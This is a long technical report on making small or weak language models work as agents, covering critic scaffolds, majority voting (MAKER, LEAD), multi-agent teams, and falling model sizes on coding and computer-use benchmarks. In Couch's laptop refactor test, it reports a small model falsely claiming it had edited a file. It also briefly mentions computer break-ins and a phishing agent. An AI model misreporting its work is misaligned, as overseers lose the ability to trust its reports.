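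If an agent can't save and restore its environment, a scaffold can still look one step ahead. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (2025) has the model propose several actions and a trained critic predict which is most likely to lead to success. The agent carries out only that action, which avoids side effects from the others. But the critic has to judge actions without seeing their results, which requires the kind of foresight the weak model lacked.

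### One small model in three roles

*Three Roles, One Model* tested how well a small model can perform by checking its own work. It ran Qwen3-8B on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and tested it on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate nine simulated apps through 457 functions. In a plain agent loop, the model completed 5.4% of 168 tasks.

The model's failures often began when it wrote a function call without reading the documentation. After an error, it guessed at other inputs instead of looking them up. The failed attempts filled the context until the model lost the login details it had already obtained, and it spent more steps trying to get them again.

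The scaffold interrupts this chain by calling the same model in three roles, with at most three calls per step. A summariser shortens the history once it grows too long, but keeps login details and results word for word. The main agent reads the shortened history and writes the next piece of code. A corrector then reviews the code with only the relevant documentation and the latest error message, so earlier mistakes can't influence it.

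The share of completed tasks rose from 5.4% to 8.9% in the full-precision model, a gain of six tasks. In a compressed version, which left room for a longer context, it rose from 3.0% to 5.9%, a gain of five. The 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (2.8% to 9.9% before and 5.5% to 14.2% after, for the full-precision model). Luck is a less likely explanation because both versions improved, but "roughly double" is an imprecise estimate.

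All of the full-precision model's gain came from the easiest third of the tasks, where success rose from 15.8% to 26.3%. It completed none of the medium or hard tasks with or without the scaffold. The causes of failure in the compressed version suggest why:

| Main cause of failure | Plain loop | Three roles |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning or planning | 43 | 54 |
| Logins and credentials | 46 | 43 |
| Wrong inputs to a function | 29 | 15 |
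| Missing or wrong function | 13 | 17 |
| Other causes | 32 | 29 |
| Total | 163 | 158 |

The corrector nearly halved the number of tasks that failed because of wrong inputs, an error that can be corrected from documentation. Most of the tasks that no longer failed this way failed for another reason instead. The researchers think that removing the mechanical errors exposed planning errors. GPT-4o assigned the causes of failure, so small differences in the table mean little. On long tasks, the isolated corrector sometimes invented login details because it couldn't see the real ones.

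For comparison, the original AppWorld evaluation recorded 7.1% for DeepSeek-Coder 33B, 20.8% for Llama-3-70B and 48.8% for GPT-4o. The scaffold brought the 8-billion-parameter model level with DeepSeek-Coder, a poor agent four times its size, but left the gap to a good agent almost unchanged.

### The price of a stronger model

If a user can stop at the first right answer, a model that is right with probability $q$ needs $1/q$ attempts on average. If each attempt costs $c$, including the check, a right answer costs $c/q$ on average. A model that is right 5% of the time needs 20 attempts, and one that is right 80% of the time needs 1.25. The weaker model is therefore cheaper only if each of its attempts costs less than a sixteenth as much as one of the stronger model's.

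In 2024, an attempt at a SWE-bench Lite issue cost 0.7 cents with DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and 13 cents with GPT-4o in the same scaffold. Brown and colleagues found that five attempts per issue with DeepSeek solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue solved 24.0% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The comparison assumes a perfect verifier that costs nothing.

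The smaller model's advantage shrinks as problems get harder. With the same amount of computation, Llama-3-8B solved more problems than Llama-3-70B on three mathematics benchmarks, but the larger model almost always solved more on competitive programming. Iyengar found that the best choice on mathematics problems also depends on the budget. When the budget was too small for even one attempt by the 70-billion-parameter model, several attempts by a small model worked best. With a large budget, using the strongest model was close to optimal.

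### Where these methods lower the floor

Search and repeated sampling help most when a check takes little time or compute and rarely passes a wrong answer, when a failed attempt does no lasting damage, and when the model has a reasonable chance of proposing the right action for the task. Formal proofs meet the first two conditions almost perfectly. Fixing a bug that already has a thorough test suite comes close, and so does breaking into a computer that allows unlimited attempts, since gaining access confirms success. On tasks like these, the minimum capability a model needs may be well below what a single attempt suggests.

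The conditions also depend on each other. The less often a model is right, the more reliable its verifier must be, so a model that is right once in two hundred attempts needs a far better verifier than one that is right once in five. Splitting a task into steps raises the chance of a right proposal, but the verifier then has to judge unfinished work, which is usually harder than judging a result. For example, a test suite can establish that a bug is gone, but it may be little help in judging whether opening a certain file was a good first step.

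Much ordinary work meets none of these three conditions. In the simulated bank described earlier, the small models almost never proposed a change to an account, so more attempts would have given a verifier little to choose from. An agent at a real bank has no answer key showing the correct final state of the database, and it can't try several ways of closing a customer's account to compare the results.

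## Whether many weak models can act as one competent agent

Voting needs only more calls to the same model, whereas search needs something that can recognise a good action or answer. The scaffold splits a task into very small steps, asks the model for each step several times, and accepts the most common answer. If right answers are more common than wrong ones, enough votes can make errors as rare as needed, and many mediocre models might then finish a task that none of them could finish alone.

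### Voting until one answer leads

Suppose a step has two possible answers, and each call to the model returns the right one with probability $p$, independently of the other calls. The scaffold keeps calling the model until one answer is $k$ votes ahead.

Any sequence of votes that ends in a win for the right answer contains some number $w$ of wrong votes and $w+k$ right ones, so its probability is $p^{w+k}(1-p)^w$. Swapping every vote gives a sequence that ends in a win for the wrong answer, with probability $p^w(1-p)^{w+k}$. The first is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as the second. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so it is also the ratio between the total chances of a right and a wrong result. Those two chances add up to 1, which gives

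$$P(\text{wrong answer wins}) = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k}$$

| Chance that one call is right | Error with one call | Error with a lead of 3 | Error with a lead of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 0.0001% | practically zero |
| 90% | 10% | 0.14% | practically zero |
| 60% | 40% | 23% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 60% | 77% | 98% |

Voting therefore also requires a minimum accuracy from each model. With two possible answers, extra votes make the result worse if each model is right less than 50% of the time. When there are more than two, the right answer can win with less than half the votes if the mistakes are spread over many wrong answers, but it still has to be the most common answer.

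Just above that floor, voting works but takes a great many model calls. The next table shows what is needed for a 90% chance of completing a million steps without an error.

| Chance that one call is right | Lead required | Average calls per step |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 40 | 200 |
| 51% | 402 | 20,100 |

Longer tasks need slightly more votes per step. If each vote is correct 90% of the time, a task ten times as long requires the winning answer to lead by only about one more vote.

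Each call has to cover only a small part of the task, though. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) shows that the expected computation grows exponentially with the number of steps in each call, because two long answers seldom match exactly. By its formula, a model that is 99% reliable per step would need over 10,000 times as much computation if each call covered 1,000 steps instead of one.

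### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues, most of them at Cognizant AI Lab, tested the idea on the Towers of Hanoi. The solver must move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^D-1$ moves. Leading reasoning models that write out the whole solution usually manage five or six disks, or up to 63 moves, and almost always fail with more. The researchers used 20 disks, which require at least 1,048,575 moves.

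Their system, MAKER, makes a separate set of calls to the model for every move. Each call receives the rules, a strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. Each returned answer counted as a vote, and the system accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other. The model was OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small model that does not reason at length before it answers.

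MAKER also discards any response longer than 750 tokens or not in the required format. Responses of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. A malformed answer was often a sign that the model's reasoning had gone wrong, which constrained decoding would have hidden.

The run succeeded without a wrong move. The scaffold settled most steps in the first three rounds of voting, although one step took 18. Each move needed at least three votes, so the run took more than 3.1 million calls. The researchers had chosen the model by estimating each candidate's error rate on a sample of steps and combining that with its price. OpenAI's o3-mini made fewer errors, but gpt-4.1-mini had the lowest estimated cost of the proprietary models, saving thousands of dollars. The open model gpt-oss-20B would have cost even less, but its hosting service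 was less reliable.

The researchers supplied both the strategy and the division into steps. Models often suggest the same strategy when asked for one, so they could probably have produced it themselves, but MAKER did not require them to. Given the strategy, every step has one right answer, and a short program could produce it, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. The system is closer to a fixed workflow than to a working agent, because the prompt leaves the models nothing to decide.

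The gpt-4.1-mini model was not weak at this task either. At one error in a thousand steps, it would have a 50% step horizon of about 700 moves on its own, if its errors were independent. Voting extended that horizon to more than a million moves, a huge gain in reliability for a model that already got almost every step right.

### Steps where most votes are wrong

The formula assumes that each call is an independent draw, and a task's average reliability is a poor guide to whether voting will help if some steps are much harder than others. Suppose two agents both average 99% reliability per step on a 100-step task. The first gets each step right 99% of the time. The second gets each of 99 steps right 99.6% of the time and the remaining step right 40% of the time, always making the same mistake when it fails that step.

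| Agent | One call per step | Lead of 3 | Lead of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal difficulty | 37% | 99.99% | practically 100% |
| One hard step | 27% | 23% | 1.7% |

For the second agent, more voting lowers its chance of completing the whole task. Copies of one model share its training, so they tend to share its misconceptions.

MAKER mostly avoided correlated errors. When gpt-4.1-mini attempted the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, it got no step wrong both times. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than would be expected if errors were independent, until the scaffold discarded long and malformed responses.

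Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found a puzzle where the problem is severe. In Checkers Jumping, $n$ red and $n$ blue pieces must swap sides along a row with one empty cell by sliding and jumping, which takes $(n+1)^2-1$ moves. As before, each prompt contained the optimal strategy and the current position, but no earlier positions. OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate near zero on most steps, but above 50% on a few of them once $n$ reached 12.

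Most of these errors came from writing out the new board, where the models miscounted long rows of identical pieces, rather than from choosing a move. o4-mini tended to drop a piece, while GPT-5.2 tended to add one. In most agent work, the environment tracks its own state, so this fault would disappear. But a consistent misreading of an error message would damage a vote in the same way.

Splitting the task so finely makes such errors permanent, because the next call receives the wrong board and has no record that could reveal the mistake. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck. Their remedy, LEAD, gives up some of the isolation:

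1. The scaffold asks for the next move several times, and accepts the answer if all the calls agree.
2. If they disagree, it asks the model to play out eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before it.
3. It discards any continuation that contradicts a move it has already accepted.
4. The remaining continuations vote on the current move, until one answer leads by three.

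This works because a step that is hard at the start of an answer can be easier in the middle of one. GPT-5.2 got the hardest step of a 15-piece puzzle right 50% of the time when it started at that step, 74% when it started one move earlier, and 100% when it started two moves earlier.

| Method (o4-mini) | 11 pieces per side | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call per move | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Voting, lead of 3 | 76% | 16% | 0% |
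| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 76% |

LEAD used about 7 million tokens per attempt at the 13-piece puzzle, which has 195 moves, while plain voting used 1.5 million. LEAD is also still vulnerable to shared errors. In the largest puzzles, GPT-5.2's calls so often all gave the same wrong move that the researchers had to raise the number of first-round votes from 17 to 70 to make it more likely that at least one would differ.

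Different models found different steps hard, so a vote among several kinds of model might avoid many shared errors. Pushkin and Abbé suggest this but didn't test it.

### Teams that divide the work

MAKER and LEAD involve no discussion between model calls. Other systems give models separate roles and let them exchange messages, which might help with tasks that nobody has divided into steps beforehand.

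The largest controlled comparison is *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature Machine Intelligence. It covers 260 configurations of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and compares a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and the scaffold joins their outputs without a vote. A centralised team has an orchestrator, a model that assigns subtasks and reviews the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate as equals. A hybrid team combines an orchestrator with direct messages between agents. The single agent and the teams had the same tools and similar token budgets.

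The preprint *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) breaks the results down by benchmark. The changes below are relative to the single agent's score, so the rise from 34.9% to 63.1% on Finance Agent counts as +81%.

| Benchmark | Work involved | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
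| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts on the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software issues | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Teams did well at financial analysis because the work divides naturally. One agent can read the news about a merger while another reads the company's filings and a third looks at the effect on operations. Crafting an item in Minecraft, by contrast, takes a few moves in a fixed order. The centralised teams split this into looking up the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting, although only the crafting was real work, and they used their budget on messages.

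Communication overhead also grows with team size. The number of turns rose faster than the number of agents, and Kim and colleagues estimate that a ten-agent team would need about 157 turns where a single agent needs seven. MAKER avoids this overhead because its calls don't communicate with each other.

The best predictor of whether a team would help was the single agent's score. When that score was above about 45%, adding agents tended to hurt performance. This rule correctly predicted whether the best of the four teams would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 cases on the two programming benchmarks, with 20 tasks per case. Kim and colleagues call it a practical selection rule, not a universal principle, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. The 45% figure comes from dividing one regression coefficient by another, and the first is not statistically distinguishable from zero.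 Single agents averaged well below 45% on three benchmarks, but teams did much better on only one.

The threshold also provides little evidence about a competence floor. *PACE* (2026) points out that it is a ceiling above which teams stop helping, not a level that models must reach before they can cooperate. The weakest models in the study, such as GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash, could already work as agents. Since the independent teams never voted, the study didn't test the kind of redundancy that made MAKER reliable.

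Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the 45% rule on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. The multi-agent team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a database agent and a policy adviser, all running the same model. It did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and domain and tied in the other. In two combinations, the single agent clearly scored below 45%. Under the rule, the team should have done better in both, but it scored 13 and 22 points lower than the single agent.

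Yang and Shi also explain how a rule like this can appear in data where it isn't true. An unlucky run lowers a single agent's score and raises the team's apparent gain over it by the same amount, so gains look larger at low scores even if the real gain is the same everywhere.

Their own team was seriously handicapped because the orchestrator never saw the descriptions of the tools. It ordered actions that didn't exist or got the inputs wrong, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of its orders for changes exactly as written. The result is therefore weak evidence against better-designed teams, but it does show that a model that works well alone can do badly as a team. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model completed 95% of the phone company's tasks alone, a score so high that the model may have seen the tasks in training. As a team of three, it completed 23%, and more than half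 of the plans it wrote as orchestrator were in a format the scaffold couldn't read.

### Small teams against one larger model

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, seems to point the other way. It compares a team built on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a single 32-billion-parameter one. In the team, an orchestrator plans and delegates to three sub-agents, which search the web, write and run Python code, and read files. The scaffold keeps a short structured record of the results for the orchestrator. The single models use the same tools directly. The researchers describe no extra training for either setup.

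| System | GAIA | AIME (mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B alone, no tools or reasoning | 4.8% | 18.3% | 44.9% |
| 8B alone, with tools and reasoning | 21.8% | 40.0% | 45.5% |
| 8B team, orchestrator reasons | 23.0% | 55.0% | 58.6% |
| 32B alone, with tools and reasoning | 23.0% | 45.0% | 60.1% |

The team tied with the larger model on GAIA, and reached 24.8% when the sub-agents also reasoned. The abstract on the conference's website says that small teams "consistently outperform" much larger models, but the table supports only the revised paper's weaker claim that they can outperform them.

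It also shows that little of the GAIA result came from teamwork. Tools and reasoning raised the lone 8-billion-parameter model's score from 4.8% to 21.8%, and the team added 1.2 points, or two questions out of 165. The gain on AIME was larger, but once the orchestrator could reason, it solved those problems without calling any sub-agent. The structured record helped this single model, whose score fell from 55.0% to 36.7% without it.

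However, the team answered in 8.5 seconds on average, while the 32-billion-parameter model took 34.3 seconds on the same hardware.

In their most informative experiment, Żywot and colleagues varied the sizes of the models in the team. With a reasoning 8-billion-parameter orchestrator, the team scored 23.0% on GAIA with 1.7-billion sub-agents, 23.0% with 8-billion ones and 23.6% with 32-billion ones. They conclude that the orchestrator, rather than the sub-agents, limits such a team. Sub-agent size did matter when the orchestrator couldn't reason: the team scored 7.9% with the smallest sub-agents and 12.7% with the 8-billion ones.

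Kim and colleagues found the opposite on BrowseComp-Plus, where strong sub-agents mattered more than a strong orchestrator. With Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator directing strong sub-agents scored 42%, while a team of only strong models scored 32%. The two results may be compatible, because Żywot and colleagues' sub-agents each answered one narrow request in a single turn, while a sub-agent on BrowseComp-Plus may have to conduct a difficult search by itself. A team seems to need a competent model in every role that involves difficult decisions, and a good division of labour can reduce the number of those roles.

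A group of weak models can partly make up for its members' weakness when the work runs in parallel. In *MECoBench* (2026), which tests agents in simulated physical environments, three 8-billion-parameter models that could communicate performed nearly as well as one 32-billion-parameter model. Adding a fourth small model made the group worse, whereas groups of the larger model kept improving up to four agents.

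### Who holds the plan

Voting mainly helps a group of models carry out a plan it has been given, not form a plan or change it when the results are bad. In MAKER, each prompt contains the plan but only the current position and the last move, so no call could detect that the plan leads to the wrong place. Meyerson and colleagues supplied a strategy for an even number of disks. With 21 disks, every vote could select the move the strategy prescribes, and the tower would still end up on the wrong peg.

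In a centralised team, one model holds the plan. It has to notice when the sub-agents' reports don't fit and decide what to do instead, and small models lack these abilities on branching tasks. Sub-agents can't easily do this because each sees only its own piece of work. Delegation can also lose information that a single agent would have kept, as when the GPT-4 agent of 2023 left out the detail that its phishing target was at Harvard. Yang and Shi measured something close to this loss by having one agent do the team's planning and reviewing in a single context, under the same budget. In the two combinations where the single agent had scored below 45%, this planning agent completed 36% and 27% of the tasks, while the team completed 12% and 19%. Part of the difference may arise because the single planner could see the tool descriptions.

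A group could vote on the plan itself, but two good plans rarely match word for word, so a verifier has to judge whether they are equivalent, and it can make mistakes. Voting also works only if the right plan is the most common one. Open models mostly failed Karmakar and Chatterjee's branching tasks, and voting could help only on tasks where the models make the right choice more often than any single wrong one. Their runs can't show how often that happens because they used temperature 0.

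Meyerson and colleagues tried a version of MAKER that makes its own plan. Some calls propose ways to split a problem in two, others vote on the proposals, and the process repeats until the pieces are small enough to solve. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers. Of the work discussed here, this comes closest to a group of calls forming a plan, but multiplication follows fixed rules and nothing happens partway through that would require a new plan.

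Even strong models do badly when agents have to coordinate. The best model in *AgentWorld* (2026), a benchmark of long group tasks, succeeded, but less than a third of its actions contributed to the result. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang says that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when they share work in pairs. Li and colleagues (2026), cited by Yang and Shi, found that small models below a minimum capability fail to collaborate at all.

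The evidence that many unreliable calls can produce one reliable process comes from tasks with a known plan and steps the model usually gets right. The teams that made their own plans and gained from working together consisted mostly of models that could already act alone. None of these experiments shows that models that fail as agents individually can, as a group, make a plan, discover from the results that it was wrong, and replace it.

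## The falling size of models that work as coding and computer-use agents

Competent models have become much smaller, although groups of weak models have not replaced a competent one. In October 2024, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) with 72 billion parameters fixed a quarter of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. A year later, a model with 4 billion parameters could fix the same share.

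The next two tables track this decline by listing the smallest open-weight model known to have reached a chosen score by each date. The sizes are upper limits, because an even smaller model may have reached the same score earlier. Neither table goes back to 2023, because SWE-bench Verified and the computer-use benchmark OSWorld both date from 2024.

### Repairing software issues

The 2024 scores come from a list of leaderboard entries in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026), and the 2025 scores come from *mini-coder* (Olmedo, 2025). The 2026 scores come from *SWE-TRACE* (2026), *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026), and the developer Ornith's model card for its 9-billion-parameter model.

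The last column applies the 6 × N × D rule, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For D, it uses Alibaba's stated totals of 18 trillion tokens for Qwen2.5 models and 36 trillion for Qwen3. Figures with an asterisk are guesses that apply the Qwen3 total to later Qwen models.

| Score to reach | Date | Model | Parameters (active) | Scaffold | Score | Training compute ($10^{23}$ FLOP) |
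|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | October 2024 | Lingma SWE-GPT 7B | 7B | Lingma agent | 18.2% | 7.6 |
| 18% | September 2025 | mini-coder-1.7b | 1.7B | mini-swe-agent | 18.6% | 3.7 |
| 25% | October 2024 | Lingma SWE-GPT 72B | 72B | Lingma agent | 28.8% | 78 |
| 25% | September 2025 | mini-coder-4b | 4B | mini-swe-agent | 26.8% | 8.6 |
| 60% | April 2026 | SWE-TRACE-30B | 30B (3B) | mini-swe-agent | 63.5% | 6.5 |
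| 60% | September 2026 | FrogNano | 4B | Leaf | 61.5% | 8.6* |
| 70% | By September 2026 | Ornith-1.5-9B | 9B | OpenHands | 70.6% | 19* |

For comparison, GPT-4 scored 22.4% in a leaderboard entry from April 2024. Models slightly larger than those in the table score higher. Alibaba Cloud reports 77.2% for Qwen3.6-27B, one point more than an earlier Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. DataNorth's *Ornith releases Ornith-1.5* reports 79.0% for an Ornith model with 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active.

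The scaffold affects these scores so much that small differences between rows mean little. Qwen3.5-4B, the model FrogNano started from, solved 8.3% of the issues with the R2E-Gym scaffold, 37.2% with Leaf and 43.8% with mini-swe-agent. *OPRD* (2026) measured 50.4% for the same model with a fourth scaffold.

Kim and colleagues built Leaf because about 96% of the small model's runs in the R2E-Gym scaffold hit the turn limit, often without submitting anything. R2E-Gym prescribes a detailed workflow and lets the model end a run only by calling a special "finish" tool. Leaf has a short prompt and five simple tools, and it treats any reply without a tool call as the end of the run. The much larger MiniMax-M2.5 scored 66.5% in both scaffolds.

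Unlike earlier studies of scaffolds, this one tested a 4-billion-parameter model and a large model in the same two scaffolds, one of which, Leaf, was built to suit the small model. The gap between the models shrank from 58 points to 29 in Leaf, so poor fit accounted for about half of it. Training closed most of the remaining gap.

Contamination may also inflate scores on SWE-bench Verified, because its issues come from public projects and a model may have seen the fixes during training. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) examines whether models have learned the skills the benchmark tests or memorised its answers, and cites OpenAI's statement that the benchmark no longer measures the coding abilities of leading models. An agent can also look up the fix during a run, so Ornith deleted the projects' version history and cut off network access before testing.

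A further problem with FrogNano is that its developers used SWE-bench Verified to decide when to move on to the next round of training. They didn't use SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of 731 tasks in four programming languages, in this way, and FrogNano scored 37.6% on it. In *Open-SWE-Traces*, Ahmad and Ludwig (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model, with 3 billion active parameters, that scored 61.7% on Verified and 36.8% on Pro. FrogNano, which has 4 billion parameters, does about as well as this model on both tests, so its Verified score doesn't seem to owe much to the way its developers used the benchmark.

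Qwen3.8-27B scored 61.7% on a version of SWE-bench Pro in which Alibaba's Qwen team had corrected faulty tasks. That score is not comparable with results on the original tasks.

### Operating a computer by screen

In OSWorld, an agent sees screenshots of a desktop and uses the mouse and keyboard to do tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. The scores below are for OSWorld-Verified, the revised version of OSWorld, and come from *EvoCUA* (2026), *UI-Mate* (2026), the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) and the model card for Qwen3.8-27B.

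| Score to reach | Date | Model | Parameters (active) | Scaffold | Score | Training compute ($10^{23}$ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 2025 | OpenCUA-72B | 72B | Screen only | 45.0% | 78 |
| 45% | January 2026 | EvoCUA-8B | 8B | Screen only, 50 steps | 46.1% | 17 |
| 75% | August 2026 | UI-Mate-27B | 27B | Screen only | 77.0% | 58* |
| 75% | November 2026 | NorthCUA-Nano | 9B | NorthCUA Harness, 100 steps | 78.9% | 19* |
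| 84% | August 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B | 27B | Not stated | 84.3% | 58* |
| 84% | November 2026 | NorthCUA-Mini | 35B (3B) | NorthCUA Harness, 100 steps | 85.3% | 6.5* |

NorthCUA-Nano was not the first 9-billion-parameter model past 75%. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* lists MAI-Gym-9B, from earlier in 2026, at 76.2%.

Published scores on this benchmark don't always measure the same thing. In *OS-Helix* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B completed 40.8% of the tasks with the mouse and keyboard alone and 56.4% when it could also run code. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) reports 79.5% for a 27-billion-parameter agent, but about 41% of its actions were typed commands and the score includes credit for partial progress.

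Scores quoted from other papers can also be wrong. *OS-Helix* lists UI-Mate-27B at 66.2%, the score *UI-Mate* gives for its 9-billion-parameter model. One of the two papers lists UI-TARS-1.5, an agent from 2025, at 42.1%, and the other lists it at 25.4%. Some researchers also train on the benchmark itself. *ComputerSD* (2026) describes training on OSWorld-Verified tasks while holding back two categories for testing.

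None of these problems is large enough to explain the overall trend. Qwen3.5-9B scores 41.8% before any specialised training, and agents of the same size now score almost twice that.

### A basic refactor on a laptop

Most of these scores come from the organisations that trained the models. *8B LLMs can almost do basic agentic coding* (Simon Couch, 2026) describes a small independent test. An agent in an ordinary coding scaffold has to carry out a simple refactor, which changes how code is organised but not how it behaves. The agent needs a few tool calls to find the right file and edit it.

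In December 2025, every model that Couch could run comfortably on a laptop failed all its attempts, while leading commercial models succeeded 80% to 100% of the time. By April 2026, two models succeeded nine times out of ten. One had 26 billion parameters, with about 4 billion active, and the other had 35 billion, with about 3 billion active. On 2 September, Couch tested five smaller models ten times each.

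| Model | Runs passed | What went wrong in the other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.2 8B | 8 of 10 | One left the file unchanged, and one filled the context window and left broken code |
| Ornith 1.5 9B | 6 of 10 | Two left the file unchanged, and two made changes that failed the tests |
| Qwen 3.8 4B Distill | 0 of 10 | It wrote code in its reply without calling a tool |
| Granite 4.2 3B | 0 of 10 | It read files and updated its plan, but never edited anything |
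| LFM 2.5 2.6B | 0 of 10 | It confused two similar file names and wrote malformed calls |

Granite 4.2 8B did as well as GPT-4.1 had on the same task. Ornith often made badly broken edits at first, but usually kept testing until it had repaired them. Ornith made 270 tool calls over ten runs, far more than the task needs.

Granite 4.2 3B made 68 tool calls, all of them to read something or update the plan. In most runs, it falsely reported in its final message that it had made the change. The small models in the simulated bank also mostly looked things up instead of changing anything.

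Couch's test doesn't establish a minimum size between 4 and 8 billion parameters, because the models differed in more than size. Couch ran all five compressed to about 4 bits per parameter, and turned off thinking for the 4-billion-parameter model because it used up its whole output allowance on a short riddle. IBM trained the larger Granite 4.2 models on agent tasks with reinforcement learning, but not the 3-billion-parameter one. IBM lists no SWE-bench Verified score for that model, while the 8-billion-parameter version has 47.7%.

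Ten runs is also a small sample, since a model that passes a quarter of the time would fail all ten about 6% of the time. FrogNano, another 4-billion-parameter model released the same month, fixes most of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, so a model of that size can work as a coding agent with the right training. Couch thought that more heavily compressed versions of larger models, or scaffolds that use fewer tokens, might also reduce the memory requirement.

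### Why small models improved

Developers now train small models on far more text per parameter. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 4,500 per parameter. IBM's Granite 4.1 8B was trained on 15 trillion, according to Doolpa's *IBM Granite 4.1 Released* (2026), or about 1,900 per parameter. It scored 68.3 on function calling, compared with 64.7 for an older 32-billion-parameter Granite model. The longer training costs more, but each call to a small model is cheaper than a call to a large one, which matters for agents that make hundreds of calls.

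Better data also helps. *EvoCUA* reports 46.1% for EvoCUA-8B and 40.2% for Step-GUI-8B, although both started from the same Qwen3 vision model. Since their size and pre-training are the same, the difference must come from the later data and training methods.

For coding, Kim and colleagues tried to match the difficulty of training tasks to the model's current ability. Reinforcement learning needs tasks that the model solves only some of the time, so their system writes a task, has the model attempt it several times, and revises the description until about half the attempts succeed. In one case, the task was to fix a function that finds the narrowest interval containing a given share of the data. The model never succeeded when the description left out whether the endpoints counted, and it always succeeded when the description named the faulty function and the error. It succeeded half the time,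 as intended, when the description specified whether the endpoints counted but not where the fault was.

Training on about 300 synthetic tasks of suitable difficulty raised the model's score from 39.4% to 49.1%. Training on real tasks of suitable difficulty raised it to 48.0%, so synthetic tasks are mainly an easier way to get tasks of the right difficulty. They may also lower how capable a model must be for reinforcement learning to work, because a developer can make the tasks easier until a weak model solves some of them.

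Small models can also learn from the outputs of larger ones, a method called distillation. Olmedo trained two small models on 400,000 records of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model at work. The larger model scored 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The 4-billion-parameter distilled model, mini-coder-4b, scored 26.8%, compared with 4.0% for a Qwen3 model of the same size without this training.

Training a student model on a teacher's runs can make it worse. In *SWE-OPD* (2026), doing so lowered the student's score on SWE-bench Verified by 3.1 points, to 54.8%. The training data included the teacher's failed and unfinished runs. Results were better with on-policy distillation, in which the student attempts the task itself and is trained toward the teacher's probabilities for what to write at each point. Like reinforcement learning, this gives the student practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

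Post-training on agent tasks can raise scores even without a teacher. FrogNano learned only through reinforcement learning on about 1,500 synthetic tasks, which raised its score from 39.4% to 61.5%. Larger models wrote tasks for it, but it was not trained on their solutions. Its score also rose from 43.8% to 56.4% in mini-swe-agent, a scaffold not used in its training.

NorthCUA-Nano's training shows how much different kinds of practice added:

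| Stage | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0, fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, the starting family | 41.8% | not given |
| After more than 100,000 varied demonstrations | 68.7% | 0.9% |
| After about 3,000 long, checked demonstrations | 76.1% | 12.0% |
| After reinforcement learning on about 2,000 tasks | 78.9% | 13.0% |

OSWorld 2.0 has longer tasks in which later work depends on earlier results. Nearly all of the improvement on it came from imitating demonstrations of complete long workflows, and reinforcement learning added little. This result doesn't fit the popular explanation that reinforcement learning produced most of the improvement in agents. But demonstrations had already produced most of the improvement on the shorter tasks, so there was less left to gain.

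Mixture-of-experts designs reduce the computation per token but not the memory the model needs. NorthCUA-Mini uses 3 billion parameters for each token, fewer than FrogNano, but needs enough memory for all 35 billion. This is why, in the 60% row of the coding table, total parameters fall from 30 billion to 4 billion while active parameters rise from 3 billion to 4 billion.

### Size and training compute

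A small model can take more compute to train than a much larger one. For GPT-3, the rule gives

$$6 \times (1.75 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) \approx 3.2 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP,}$$

and for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 36 trillion tokens it gives

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (3.6 \times 10^{13}) \approx 1.7 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP.}$$

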